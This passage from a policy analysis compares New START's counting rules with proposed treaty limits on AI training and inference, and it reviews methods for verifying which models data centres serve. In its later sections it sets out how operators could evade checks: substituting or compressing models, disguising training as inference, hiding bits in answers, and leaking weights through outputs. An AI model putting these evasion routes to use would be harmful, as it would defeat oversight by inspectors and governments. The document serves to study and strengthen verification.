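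The second row includes most of the first, so the two should not be multiplied together. Both are rough, and the first rests on a single year. But even 5.5 times in three years would be a large change for a treaty limit. If permitted work grows by a factor g each year, the parties can hold it steady only by lowering the limit to

original limit ÷ g^t

after t years. With g at 1.8, they would have to halve the limit about every 14 months. With g at 8.5, they would have to halve it every four months, which is faster than most governments can agree on an agenda. They could write an automatic reduction into the treaty, but they would have to guess the rate in advance.

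This can be overstated. A score that was alarming in 2025 may be commonplace by 2028, when defenders will have the same abilities, so a thousand times as much AI work at that level may not be a thousand times as dangerous. The newest models also tend to be larger and to use more tokens per task, which partly offsets the efficiency gains for anyone who wants the best available. A cap would probably still constrain operators from the first day. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so operators would have strong reasons to use their full allowance and to look for ways around the cap.

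### A limit that an operator can cross in minutes

A limit on served models may seem pointless if an operator can break it in 15 minutes and undo the breach just as quickly. New START gave a host up to 24 hours to get inspectors to a base, which would be enough time for an operator to do both.

The best reply is that the quarter of an hour assumes 17,400 accelerators are already available, and obtaining them takes much longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of accelerators, one to two years to build a large data centre, and four to five years to build a new chip factory. These are typical times, and a determined company can beat them. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 accelerators, in 122 days. Even so, four months is long enough for another government to notice the construction and object.

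New hardware also makes up a large part of the world's AI computing power. If that computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, as Li estimates, only 38% (1 ÷ 2.6) of the year-end total existed at the start of the year. A developer that could not get new accelerators would soon have far less capacity than its competitors. Control over new hardware could therefore restrain growth within about a year.

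It would do much less to prevent a sudden breach, because so many accelerators already exist. Suppose an agreement lets a developer use 10,000 GB300s for inference and sets no limit on training, and the developer has another 50,000 for that. By pausing its training and loading a finished model, it could go from 575,000 agents to 3.45 million in under an hour. New START dealt with a similar danger by limiting empty launchers and full ones together. If an agreement capped a developer's accelerators at T in total and I for inference, the most it could add without obtaining more would be

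T − I.

With a total cap (T) of 12,000 and an inference limit (I) of 10,000, the developer could exceed the inference limit by up to 20%. But the total cap would also restrict training, and developers would resist a limit on training much more than a limit on serving.

Rented accelerators are harder to deal with, because New START has no equivalent, such as a launcher for hire. Epoch AI found that cloud companies often let customers use hundreds or even a few thousand accelerators for weeks, sometimes with as little as six hours' notice. A thousand GB300s would add 57,500 agents, and a developer could rent from several companies at once. Epoch AI noted in a separate analysis that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so there is plenty to rent or buy.

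An agreement could close part of this gap by counting accelerators by location, regardless of who uses them. The limit would then apply to countries instead of developers. Bogaart and colleagues report that the two largest shares of the world's AI computing power since 2022 have gone to the United States (72%) and China (about 10%). An equal limit set anywhere between those two levels would force the United States to shut down accelerators while leaving China free to add more.

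## Proposals to cap the running of AI models

Several authors have drafted international limits on AI computation, mostly for training. Three of the drafts also deal with running finished models, in very different ways. None of the three cites New START's counting rules, so the comparisons here with the treaty are analogies.

All three measure computation in operations, which technical papers call floating-point operations, or FLOP.

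### Aguirre's speed limit

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk. He wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and proposes two limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The total computation behind any output of an AI model could not exceed 10^27 operations, more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote, and the rate of computation could not exceed 10^20 operations a second. Companies would have to report their computation once it reached 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 a second.

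Aguirre admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. He chose computation because regulators can measure it and because a few companies make the necessary chips. He compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium and names the International Atomic Energy Agency as the precedent for an enforcement body.

The essay's *Appendixes* define the rate:

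inference compute rate = operations used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs.

The operations counted include every computation that could have changed the output. If another AI system wrote part of the input, its computation counts too, unless a person has since changed that input significantly. The 10^27 limit is counted the same way and includes training. A distilled model's total therefore includes the training of the larger model it imitates, which closes one loophole in rules based on model size.

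The appendixes add that when a model runs steadily, the rate is roughly the speed of the whole cluster. This shortcut gives a very different answer from the definition when one cluster serves many people. The service that ran a million coding agents on Mistral's Large 4 needed about 17,400 GB300s, each capable of 5 × 10^15 operations a second. Together they can perform 8.7 × 10^19 operations a second, just under the cap, so the shortcut would allow about 1.15 million agents. Under the definition, however, each agent is a separate series of outputs, because one customer's agent has no effect on another's. An agent writing 60 tokens a second uses about 6 × 10^12 operations a second to write them, some 17 million times below the cap, so the cap would not limit how many agents the operator could run.

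The definition seems to suit Aguirre's purpose better. Agents that send each other messages affect each other's outputs, so a million agents working together on one research project would count as one system, while a million separate assistants would not. Inspectors could apply the shortcut much more easily, because they could work out a cluster's speed from its hardware without knowing which agents were in contact.

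Both versions limit each system or cluster rather than each company or country, so an operator near the cap could build a second cluster. This is like limiting how many warheads one missile can carry without limiting the number of missiles. The shortcut counts a cluster's capacity regardless of what it is running, while the definition counts what it is actually running, as New START counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles. Neither version counts stored models or the number of systems below the limits. Aguirre would cover some of those systems with liability and licensing rules.

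He expects the caps to become harder to maintain. He estimates that it would take about 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators to reach the reporting threshold, but only about 100 of the newer B200s. The cap is 100 times the reporting threshold, or roughly 100,000 H100s. As chips improve, smaller clusters will reach the cap, and governments may also have to lower it as algorithms improve.

### The MIRI agreement and existing models

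*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop large training runs but let people keep using existing models. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to be catastrophic unless researchers first learn to control it. A longer version from 2025 includes a full draft treaty with commentary.

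The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The draft limits any further training of a model that predates the agreement to 10^23 operations. When developers use low-precision arithmetic, the draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Scher and colleagues put the number of existing models over the main limit at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. Because developers had published the weights of many of them, the group concluded that nobody could stop people from running them, but that governments could stop anyone from modifying them heavily. If the 4,000 accelerators that Mistral used to train Large 4 each averaged 10^15 operations a second for two months, training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the limit. Mistral could keep serving the model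 under the agreement. But the company trained it for three more weeks after the preview version, and if the agreement had taken effect at that point, this training would have had to stop after about seven hours on the same machines.

The draft also requires any group of chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. According to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, this limit is twice the number the book describes as clearly safe. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The four-bit version of Large 4 needs about 705 gigabytes, so nine H100s could run it outside the monitored sites, though only for a few users at a time.

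Article VII of the draft provides for continuous inspection inside those sites. A technical body could limit the speed of the connections between chips, the rate at which the chips calculate or read from memory, and the numerical precision they use. If it still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. These powers are meant to help the body distinguish permitted inference from banned training. Some of them could greatly reduce inference, but the draft sets no numerical limit on how much inference anyone can run.

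The distinction between training and running models matters because the same chips can do both. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in under three hours. Slow connections between chips are meant to prevent this, since chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had already described a weakness of this method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Slow connections may barely delay a training run that consists mostly of inference with only occasional updates to the weights, as reinforcement learning can. They could also make permitted inference less efficient, because NVIDIA's best results depend partly on fast links between 72 accelerators. The technical body could avoid some of that loss by slowing only the links between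 groups of 72, but then each group could still train at full speed.

The MIRI draft would count chips, the equivalent of New START's launchers, but would not cap their total number. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction, much as a launcher counted under New START until its owner had followed the agreed procedures for removing it. The coalition could also limit annual chip production to prevent break-out, which New START's 800 limit was also meant to prevent. The draft does not count loaded model copies or the work they do, which are the nearest equivalents of the 1,550 warheads.

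Scher and colleagues mention New START only as a precedent for governments doing their own verification and using national technical means. They also write that START I limited the size of nuclear stockpiles, but the treaty limited only deployed warheads. Its exclusion of stored warheads is the part of the precedent most relevant to stored AI models.

### Miotti's ban on possession

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, drafted a shorter and stricter treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 operations. According to its summary, governments would agree not to develop AI systems above this threshold. His companion policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), also describes the cap as a limit on development.

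The treaty text goes much further, requiring governments in Article II to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold. Storing such a model would break the treaty just as serving it to the public would, so the draft has no equivalent of New START's distinction between deployed and non-deployed weapons. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles altogether, although Miotti names the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as his models.

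Anyone developing or using a model that took between 10^21 and 10^24 operations to develop would have to show that they were following safety rules. An operator could run any number of copies of a permitted model, at any speed. Governments would also have to prepare and test emergency plans, which might include withdrawing customers' access to a dangerous model. Withdrawing access would work for a model on its developer's own machines, but not for one that people had already downloaded.

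A ban on possessing models trained with more than 10^24 operations was easier to imagine in 2023, when Miotti could describe that figure as about the size of ChatGPT. Now it would make every downloaded copy of Large 4 illegal, and nobody knows where those copies are. MIRI's draft has the same training limit but avoids this problem by tolerating possession of the model files and monitoring chips instead.

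| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training, in operations | 10^27, counting everything behind an output | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^24 |
| Limit on running finished models | 10^20 operations a second for each system | No fixed amount, but monitoring above 16 H100s | Complete ban above the training limit, no fixed amount below it |
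| Stored models | Not limited | Not limited | Banned above the training limit |
| What it counts, in New START's terms | Contents or capacity of each system | Containers, without a cap | Neither, because it bans a class of object |
| What it leaves uncounted | Number of systems | Copies and the work they do | Copies of permitted models |

None of the three sets a ceiling on the total amount of AI that one country or company has in service, which would be the counterpart to New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

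### How extra inference gets around a training limit

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a finished model can often do better with more computation for each task. Limits on training depend on the assumption that training fixes what a model can do, which Ord considers no longer safe for this reason.

One of his examples is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. When the final network chose its moves directly, it had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When the same network guided a search through thousands of possible continuations, the rating was 5,185, far above any human player. The weights were identical, so the difference came from computation during play.

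Language models can use extra computation to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training:

effective training = actual training × (increase in inference)^0.7.

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations (10^24 × 10,000^0.7). A developer could stay within the MIRI or Miotti limit and still get most of the performance that Aguirre's limit allows, although Aguirre's is a thousand times higher.

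The studies Ord draws on suggest an exponent between 0.5 and 1, which would put the result anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28. Many methods also stop helping after a certain point, and the gains are largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. But Ord noted that OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

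*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European Union's AI Act, a US executive order that has since been revoked and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes any obligations tied to inference. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen for models that need attention, but not as a complete system of regulation. Scher and colleagues also list inference scaling among the developments that could weaken their proposed agreement.

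A limit that includes inference is hard to write. Ord points out that a training threshold regulates dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone was using the object. Another difficulty is that a single answer uses far less compute than training. With Ord's round numbers, a model with a trillion parameters uses about 10^15 operations to write an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens. An answer that used ten thousand times as much would take 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 used in training.

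Aguirre's 10^27 limit adds training and inference compute together, so the extra inference would hardly change the total. His rate limit does little better, because if the system took ten seconds to answer, it would run at 10^18 operations a second, enough to require a report but only 1% of the cap. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, with a weight on each. This measure has the same form as Ord's rule and would adequately reflect a 10,000-fold increase in inference. But regulators would have to agree on the weights and on how much inference to attribute to one task.

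A cap on total inference would not stop this either. Ord imagines someone using 100,000 times the normal computation on a few important problems, and one such problem would use only about a tenth of the million-agent service's computation. But a total cap would force the operator to choose between running many agents and giving each one more computation. If every agent used 100 times as much, the same machines could run only 10,000 of them. Inference scaling therefore gives some support to a total cap, as a limit on how widely an operator can use its most capable systems.

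### The case against limiting use

New START's limits deprived nobody of a service they relied on, because a warhead does no less useful work in storage than on a missile. Most running AI models, by contrast, are doing ordinary jobs. Miotti can argue that a training cap would affect only a few companies and would not affect most AI research, such as work on cancer detection. A cap on total use would affect everyone who uses a capped model, including cancer researchers.

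Such a cap would also ration AI by price. Demand for tokens already appears to be growing faster than supply, and a cap would make the shortage worse. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference. If capacity went to the highest bidders, criminals running a profitable fraud could outbid a hospital for it.

Exemptions might help, but they would be difficult to administer. MIRI's technical body could exempt medical technology and self-driving vehicles from the training limits by examining a fairly small number of large projects. To exempt useful inference, officials would need to know what millions of requests were for. Ansari warns that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating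 a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing anything dangerous. They say the second check might become impossible as models improve.

A tight limit on use would also weaken a country's reason to accept inspections. Under the MIRI draft, a country that joins can keep its chips and go on using them, and a tight limit would take away much of that benefit. The burden would fall mainly on those who comply. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference and found none adequate against a capable government that was serving the models itself.

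Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found a related problem with hidden hardware. As the computation needed for a violation falls, tracking new chips and watching declared ones should remain feasible, but finding undeclared chips probably will not. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Many of these may be in ordinary use, but a cap that left them out would restrain harmless work in declared data centres more reliably than harmful work elsewhere.

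These objections are strong against a cap on total use but much weaker against Aguirre's cap. Under his definition, an ordinary agent is so far below the limit that its user would never notice the limit. But the same definition would also let a company run millions of separate agents for fraud or hacking without approaching the limit, as long as the agents didn't work together.

The MIRI group accepts that its approach will be suitable only for a limited time. The approach allows inference largely because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Scher and colleagues write that governments would have to control inference as well as training once running a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. A total cap would be more useful against automated research, which can use many agents at once, than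 against a catastrophe that a few copies could cause.

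## Verifying which models a data centre is serving

An operator might declare that a data centre is running 4,000 copies of one permitted model. Inspectors would want to know whether that is true and whether the machines are doing anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

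### Why undeclared uses are harder to check

Inspectors can test a declaration. If an operator says that a certain model wrote a certain answer, inspectors can run that model to check the claim. An undeclared use leaves no record, so inspectors have to account for everything the known machines could have done and then look for machines they don't know about.

New START's inspectors had trouble with undeclared missiles too, but a crew could not change what was in a silo without opening its door, whereas an accelerator can switch from a permitted model to a banned one within minutes. Inference also needs relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automatically checking the content of all inference for banned research, and concludes that this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

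Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments deal with secret data centres by tracking chips instead of searching for the sites, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor and several small sites can work together as one large one. Governments would first have to locate the chips, by monitoring the factories that make them or by having owners declare them and inspecting the sites. They would then have to keep monitoring the chips. Chips already in use are harder to account for, because an owner could leave some out of the declaration.

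A ceiling on stored copies would be impossible to check. If an agreement allowed three copies of each model, an employee could make a fourth copy of a one-terabyte model in under two minutes, at 10 gigabytes a second, and take it home on a drive. An unplugged drive uses no power and gives off no radiation, and an encrypted file looks like random data. Inspectors who found three copies could not know whether there was a fourth, and an honest operator could not show them that there wasn't. Any checking therefore has to happen where models run.

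### Re-running a sample of answers

The most direct way to check a declared model is to repeat some of its work. The operator records each request, the answer and the settings. Inspectors pick some records at random, rerun those requests on the declared model in a cluster that both sides trust, and see whether the answers match.

The answers can differ even when the operator is honest. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same request 1,000 times, always choosing its top-ranked token, and produced 80 different answers.

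Their method, whose name is short for "divergence from reference", allows for rounding by removing the other source of variation, which is chance. Models usually choose each token partly at random. In a common procedure, the software calculates a total for every possible token,

total = model's score + temperature × random number,

and picks the token with the highest total. The temperature is a setting that controls how much chance matters. The random numbers come from a starting number called a seed, so inspectors who know the seed can generate the same ones. Any remaining difference must come from the model's scores.

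If the inspectors' copy would have picked the same token, the divergence is zero. Otherwise, it is the difference between the inspectors' highest total and their total for the token the operator reported. A divergence of 0.01 probably comes from rounding, while a divergence of 5 suggests that a different model wrote the token. Inspectors average the divergence over many tokens and compare it with the average from honest runs.

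Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with between 8 billion and 30 billion parameters in nine set-ups each, generating about a million tokens per set-up. Five set-ups were honest but used different chips or software, and four had a deliberate fault. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between operator and verifier. With false alarms held to 1%, the method could almost perfectly identify a model compressed from 16 bits per parameter to four. This took about 300 tokens in good conditions and a few thousand for the largest model on mixed chips. The method sometimes could not distinguish a very small change, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, from rounding noise.

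Detecting compression would help a treaty because an operator could compress a model to load more copies than it had declared. A completely different model should be easier to detect, although none of the nine set-ups included one. The check requires no extra computing from the operator, and the inspectors' cluster can read a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast as writing it token by token.

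*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's internal calculations instead of its tokens. Every 32 tokens, the operator saves a 258-byte record of the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer. Rounding affects the largest numbers least. Inspectors repeat the calculation and count how many of the 128 fail to match. In tests on four models with up to 70 billion parameters, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches and runs with the wrong model had at least 125. Secretly changing the instructions given to the model produced at least 67 mismatches.

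With a cutoff of 38, the method made no errors. Ong and colleagues chose that cutoff after analysing their error statistics, which normally makes a perfect score less impressive, but the gap between 28 and 125 is wide enough that the timing hardly matters here. They are less confident about detecting a model that someone has retrained slightly.

A cheating operator could also have a small undeclared model write an answer and then have the declared model read it. The declared model would produce a valid record for text it had not written. DiFR makes this much harder, because the text also has to match the seed.

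Both methods require inspectors to have the model's weights. Customers of AI services already face a similar problem without the weights, because a company can charge for one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways a company can avoid being caught, such as serving the cheaper model for only some requests, or recognising benchmark questions and answering those with the model customers paid for. The developer of the Kimi K2 model found that some other companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to its own in how they used software tools.

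*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. The test uses a reference fingerprint for each of 16 models from 10 families, and it can estimate what share of a relay's answers comes from a substitute model. Such tests should catch companies that substitute models to save money, but a government trying to deceive another would try harder to evade them. Karvonen and colleagues showed that some tests take little effort to evade. They adjusted a compressed model's temperature until a standard statistical check that ignores the seed did barely better than chance, though DiFR still detected the compressed model.

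### How many answers to sample

The formula for picking missiles, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also works for answers. If 1% of answers come from an undeclared model and inspectors recognise every one they sample, the chance that 300 random samples include at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

New START's inspectors could open ten missiles a year. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that re-running a model's answers would cost a few dollars per million tokens in computing. At that price, re-running 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about a dollar, so data centre inspectors could do it every hour.

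The number of samples needed does not depend on how many answers the service produces. But 1% of a service running a million agents is 10,000 agents, which may be too many to leave undetected. To detect a group of 100 agents, or 0.01%, with the same 95% probability, inspectors would need about 30,000 samples.

Inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 300 samples will produce about three false alarms, and an operator cheating on 1% of its answers would produce about the same number of correct flags. To reduce false alarms, inspectors could replay the flagged answers on the same type of chip the operator used, which makes the comparison more accurate, or use a stricter threshold and longer answers.

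Sampling cannot detect undeclared work that is missing from the records inspectors sample. An operator could run a banned model on separate machines and leave its answers out of those records. Then p is zero for the recorded answers, and so is the chance of detection, however many answers inspectors sample.

### Taps on the network

One way to get complete records is to copy all the data that enters or leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a monitoring device, or tap, on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The traffic contains customers' requests and company secrets, so the device would send inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data. It is impractical to work out the data from the hash, but changing the data changes the hash.

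If inspectors later ask about a record, the operator produces the original in a secure facility, and the hash shows whether anyone has altered it. As with New START's warhead lists, the operator commits to every record before learning which ones inspectors will pick.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A splitter divides the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator can see everything the inspectors receive. An operator could hide messages in spare fields in the traffic, so the device also overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate.

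An operator could still hide messages in the answers themselves. Replays have to tolerate small differences, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. A cluster of 200,000 accelerators, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More exact replays would reduce this. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the system but not built it, and expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

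A tap also reveals little about work that stays inside the building. A banned model could work on a problem for a month and send out only a one-line answer.

### Power meters and compute accounting

Compute accounting addresses this by checking that declared workloads add up to all the computing a data centre could have done. The operator lists what each accelerator did and when, and inspectors re-run part of the list to confirm it. Whatever remains is unexplained:

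unexplained computing = total capacity − confirmed declared work.

An honest operator will have plenty of unexplained capacity, because demand varies and some machines sit idle. Inspectors need a way to confirm that those machines were idle. Every calculation uses energy, so a power meter that the operator cannot tamper with seems a natural choice.

It turns out to be a weak check when used alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured NVIDIA's A100 accelerators and found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the precision of the arithmetic. Even at a fixed precision, the data could double it. An operator could therefore do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on hidden work. The most the meter would miss is

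hidden operations = (uncertainty in declared energy + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation,

as long as the hidden work also fits in the time the chip has left.

In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity and the operator fills the other 58% of the time with lower-precision arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. The hidden work then equals 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times the chip's full capacity at the declared precision. This bound assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once, but a schedule Kimpson and colleagues constructed could still hide 41%. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including re-running the declared work under known operating conditions, the bound fell to 5.9%.

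If that figure held for newer accelerators, an operator declaring a million agents could hide capacity for about 59,000 more. Compute accounting could therefore rule out a second service as large as the declared one, but not a smaller one that might still be dangerous.

The pattern of a chip's power use reveals more about its workload than the total does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They also disguised training as inference in four ways. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, with no examples of them in its training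 data. The fourth mixed small training updates with ordinary inference, and the classifier detected it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule designed for that disguise raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only permitted work and had the monitor flag anything that looked different. On one H200 with a very small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

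The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which is made on the operator's own machine. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed the best-disguised training run completely and raised no false alarms that could have warned inspectors of a problem. Kimpson likens the recording to the template in warhead verification, where inspectors compare weapons with a reference warhead and the hard part is proving that the reference is genuine.

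Putting a probe on every accelerator would be a large undertaking. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead uses a single meter outside the chips to look for training in a whole data centre's power use, though so far only with modelled data.

All these experiments tested for hidden training, so they don't show whether a probe could tell one served model from another. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognised inference on unfamiliar models, which suggests that different models look fairly similar to it. Other researchers have worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic field, but the operators in those studies were not trying to hide it.

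### Reports from the chip and cryptographic proofs

An accelerator could also report what it is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "guarantee processors" that would issue verifiable receipts showing what data the chips processed and how. Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods like this could eventually have the smallest margin of error. But the operator physically controls the chip, and anyone who extracts its secret key can forge its reports. NVIDIA already sells accelerators with some of the necessary security features, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced government.

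Existing chips also report simpler measurements, such as temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine of these, read once a second, with no measurable slowdown. An earlier method using a detailed profiling tool increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%. But these simpler measurements reach inspectors through the operator's own software, which could replay readings from an earlier, permitted job.

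Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. The trouble is the cost. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model needs a pass for each token, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. (Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof and give 986 seconds for producing one, which also comes to weeks.)

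Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that this avoids repeated work but produces a single, larger proof, which makes memory a tighter constraint. Even if a proof took little compute, it would cover only the answers an operator chose to declare.

### Keeping the weights inside a watched building

Monitoring all of a model's inference requires knowing everywhere it runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This makes leaving stored models uncounted less appealing, because inspectors would still have to make sure that none got out. A missing warhead is no use without a suitable missile or bomber, but a missing model needs only accelerators, which its new owner can rent.

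Re-running answers could help here too, by revealing weights hidden in outgoing text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that such checks limit an attacker to smuggling out less than 0.5% of the information the answers could otherwise carry. In its example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. Cankaya and colleagues estimate under three days, assuming a similar rate of leakage but a far busier data centre. The checks therefore protect a small service much better than a large one.

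Inspectors could check how declared data centres were using a model like Mistral's Large 4, but they could not expect to see all of its inference, because anyone can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

### The cost in secrets

More monitoring gives more assurance but also reveals more sensitive information. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that this could make an AI agreement harder to reach even as monitoring improves. Records of chips, networks and usage could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A government that fears this will restrict what inspectors see. That leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can use this doubt to demand more access. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because inspectors can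 use the same tools to find both violations and secrets, including in data they collected years earlier.

Daley's main example is an agreement on training runs. The problem looks worse for served models, because re-running their answers requires the weights and often customers' private requests.

Designs that try to avoid this problem separate the result of a check from the information behind it. Cankaya and colleagues would give inspectors hashes and keep the original records for a secure facility, which could re-run the answers and release only whether they matched. Daley calls this property "filterability" and adds that the inspected country must be able to check what the inspectors took away. The splitter on the hash cable would allow this. Daley considers it conjecture that such a system would hold up against a government. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted cluster "a tall order" because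 each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

Even a perfect filter would not settle how much checking is enough. During the test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Governments would have to make the same kind of judgement about whether 300 sampled answers were enough or 30,000 were needed.

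Daley recommends joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades. AI would need much shorter cycles.

### Counterparts to New START's methods

Apart from Kimpson's comparison with warhead templates, the matches here are analogies that the verification papers do not make themselves.

| New START | Possible counterpart for served models | Current state |
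|---|---|---|
| Data exchanges and notifications | Logs of what each accelerator ran, with hashes to prevent later changes | Logging is possible now, but the full network tap is unbuilt |
| Identifiers on missiles | Serial numbers or secret keys on accelerators | Available, but keys may not be secure against a government |
| Counting warheads on a chosen missile | Re-running randomly chosen answers | Works in experiments on open models |
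| Covers over reentry vehicles | A jointly trusted cluster or zero-knowledge proofs | The cluster does not exist, and proofs are too slow |
| Satellites | Satellite images of data centres | Can help find large sites, but cannot identify models |

Identifiers suit accelerators better than models. An accelerator, like a missile, can be in only one place, but the hash of a weights file can correctly appear on a thousand machines at once. An operator can also get a new hash by changing a single weight.

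Satellite images can show a data centre but not which model it is serving, much as they could not show how many warheads were in a silo. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. This fairly describes the difficulty of judging whether a model is dangerous. Checking whether a model is the declared one is easier, and the mismatch counts in TOPLOC are much the same kind of measurement as a neutron reading.

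AI most lacks an equivalent of the covers that let New START inspectors count warheads without learning how they worked. The best tests for served models start by loading the weights, so inspectors would need access to the model itself. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the technical methods until research advances substantially. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with much less preparation, though how well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

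## Models used inside a company but not released

New START counted a missile on a submarine at sea as deployed, although no inspector could see it there. Similarly, a developer can run an AI model privately before any customer has access to it. Staff may use the model to write code, and thousands of the company's software agents may use it to do research. Whether a model that is served but not released counts toward a treaty limit depends on how the parties define "deployed".

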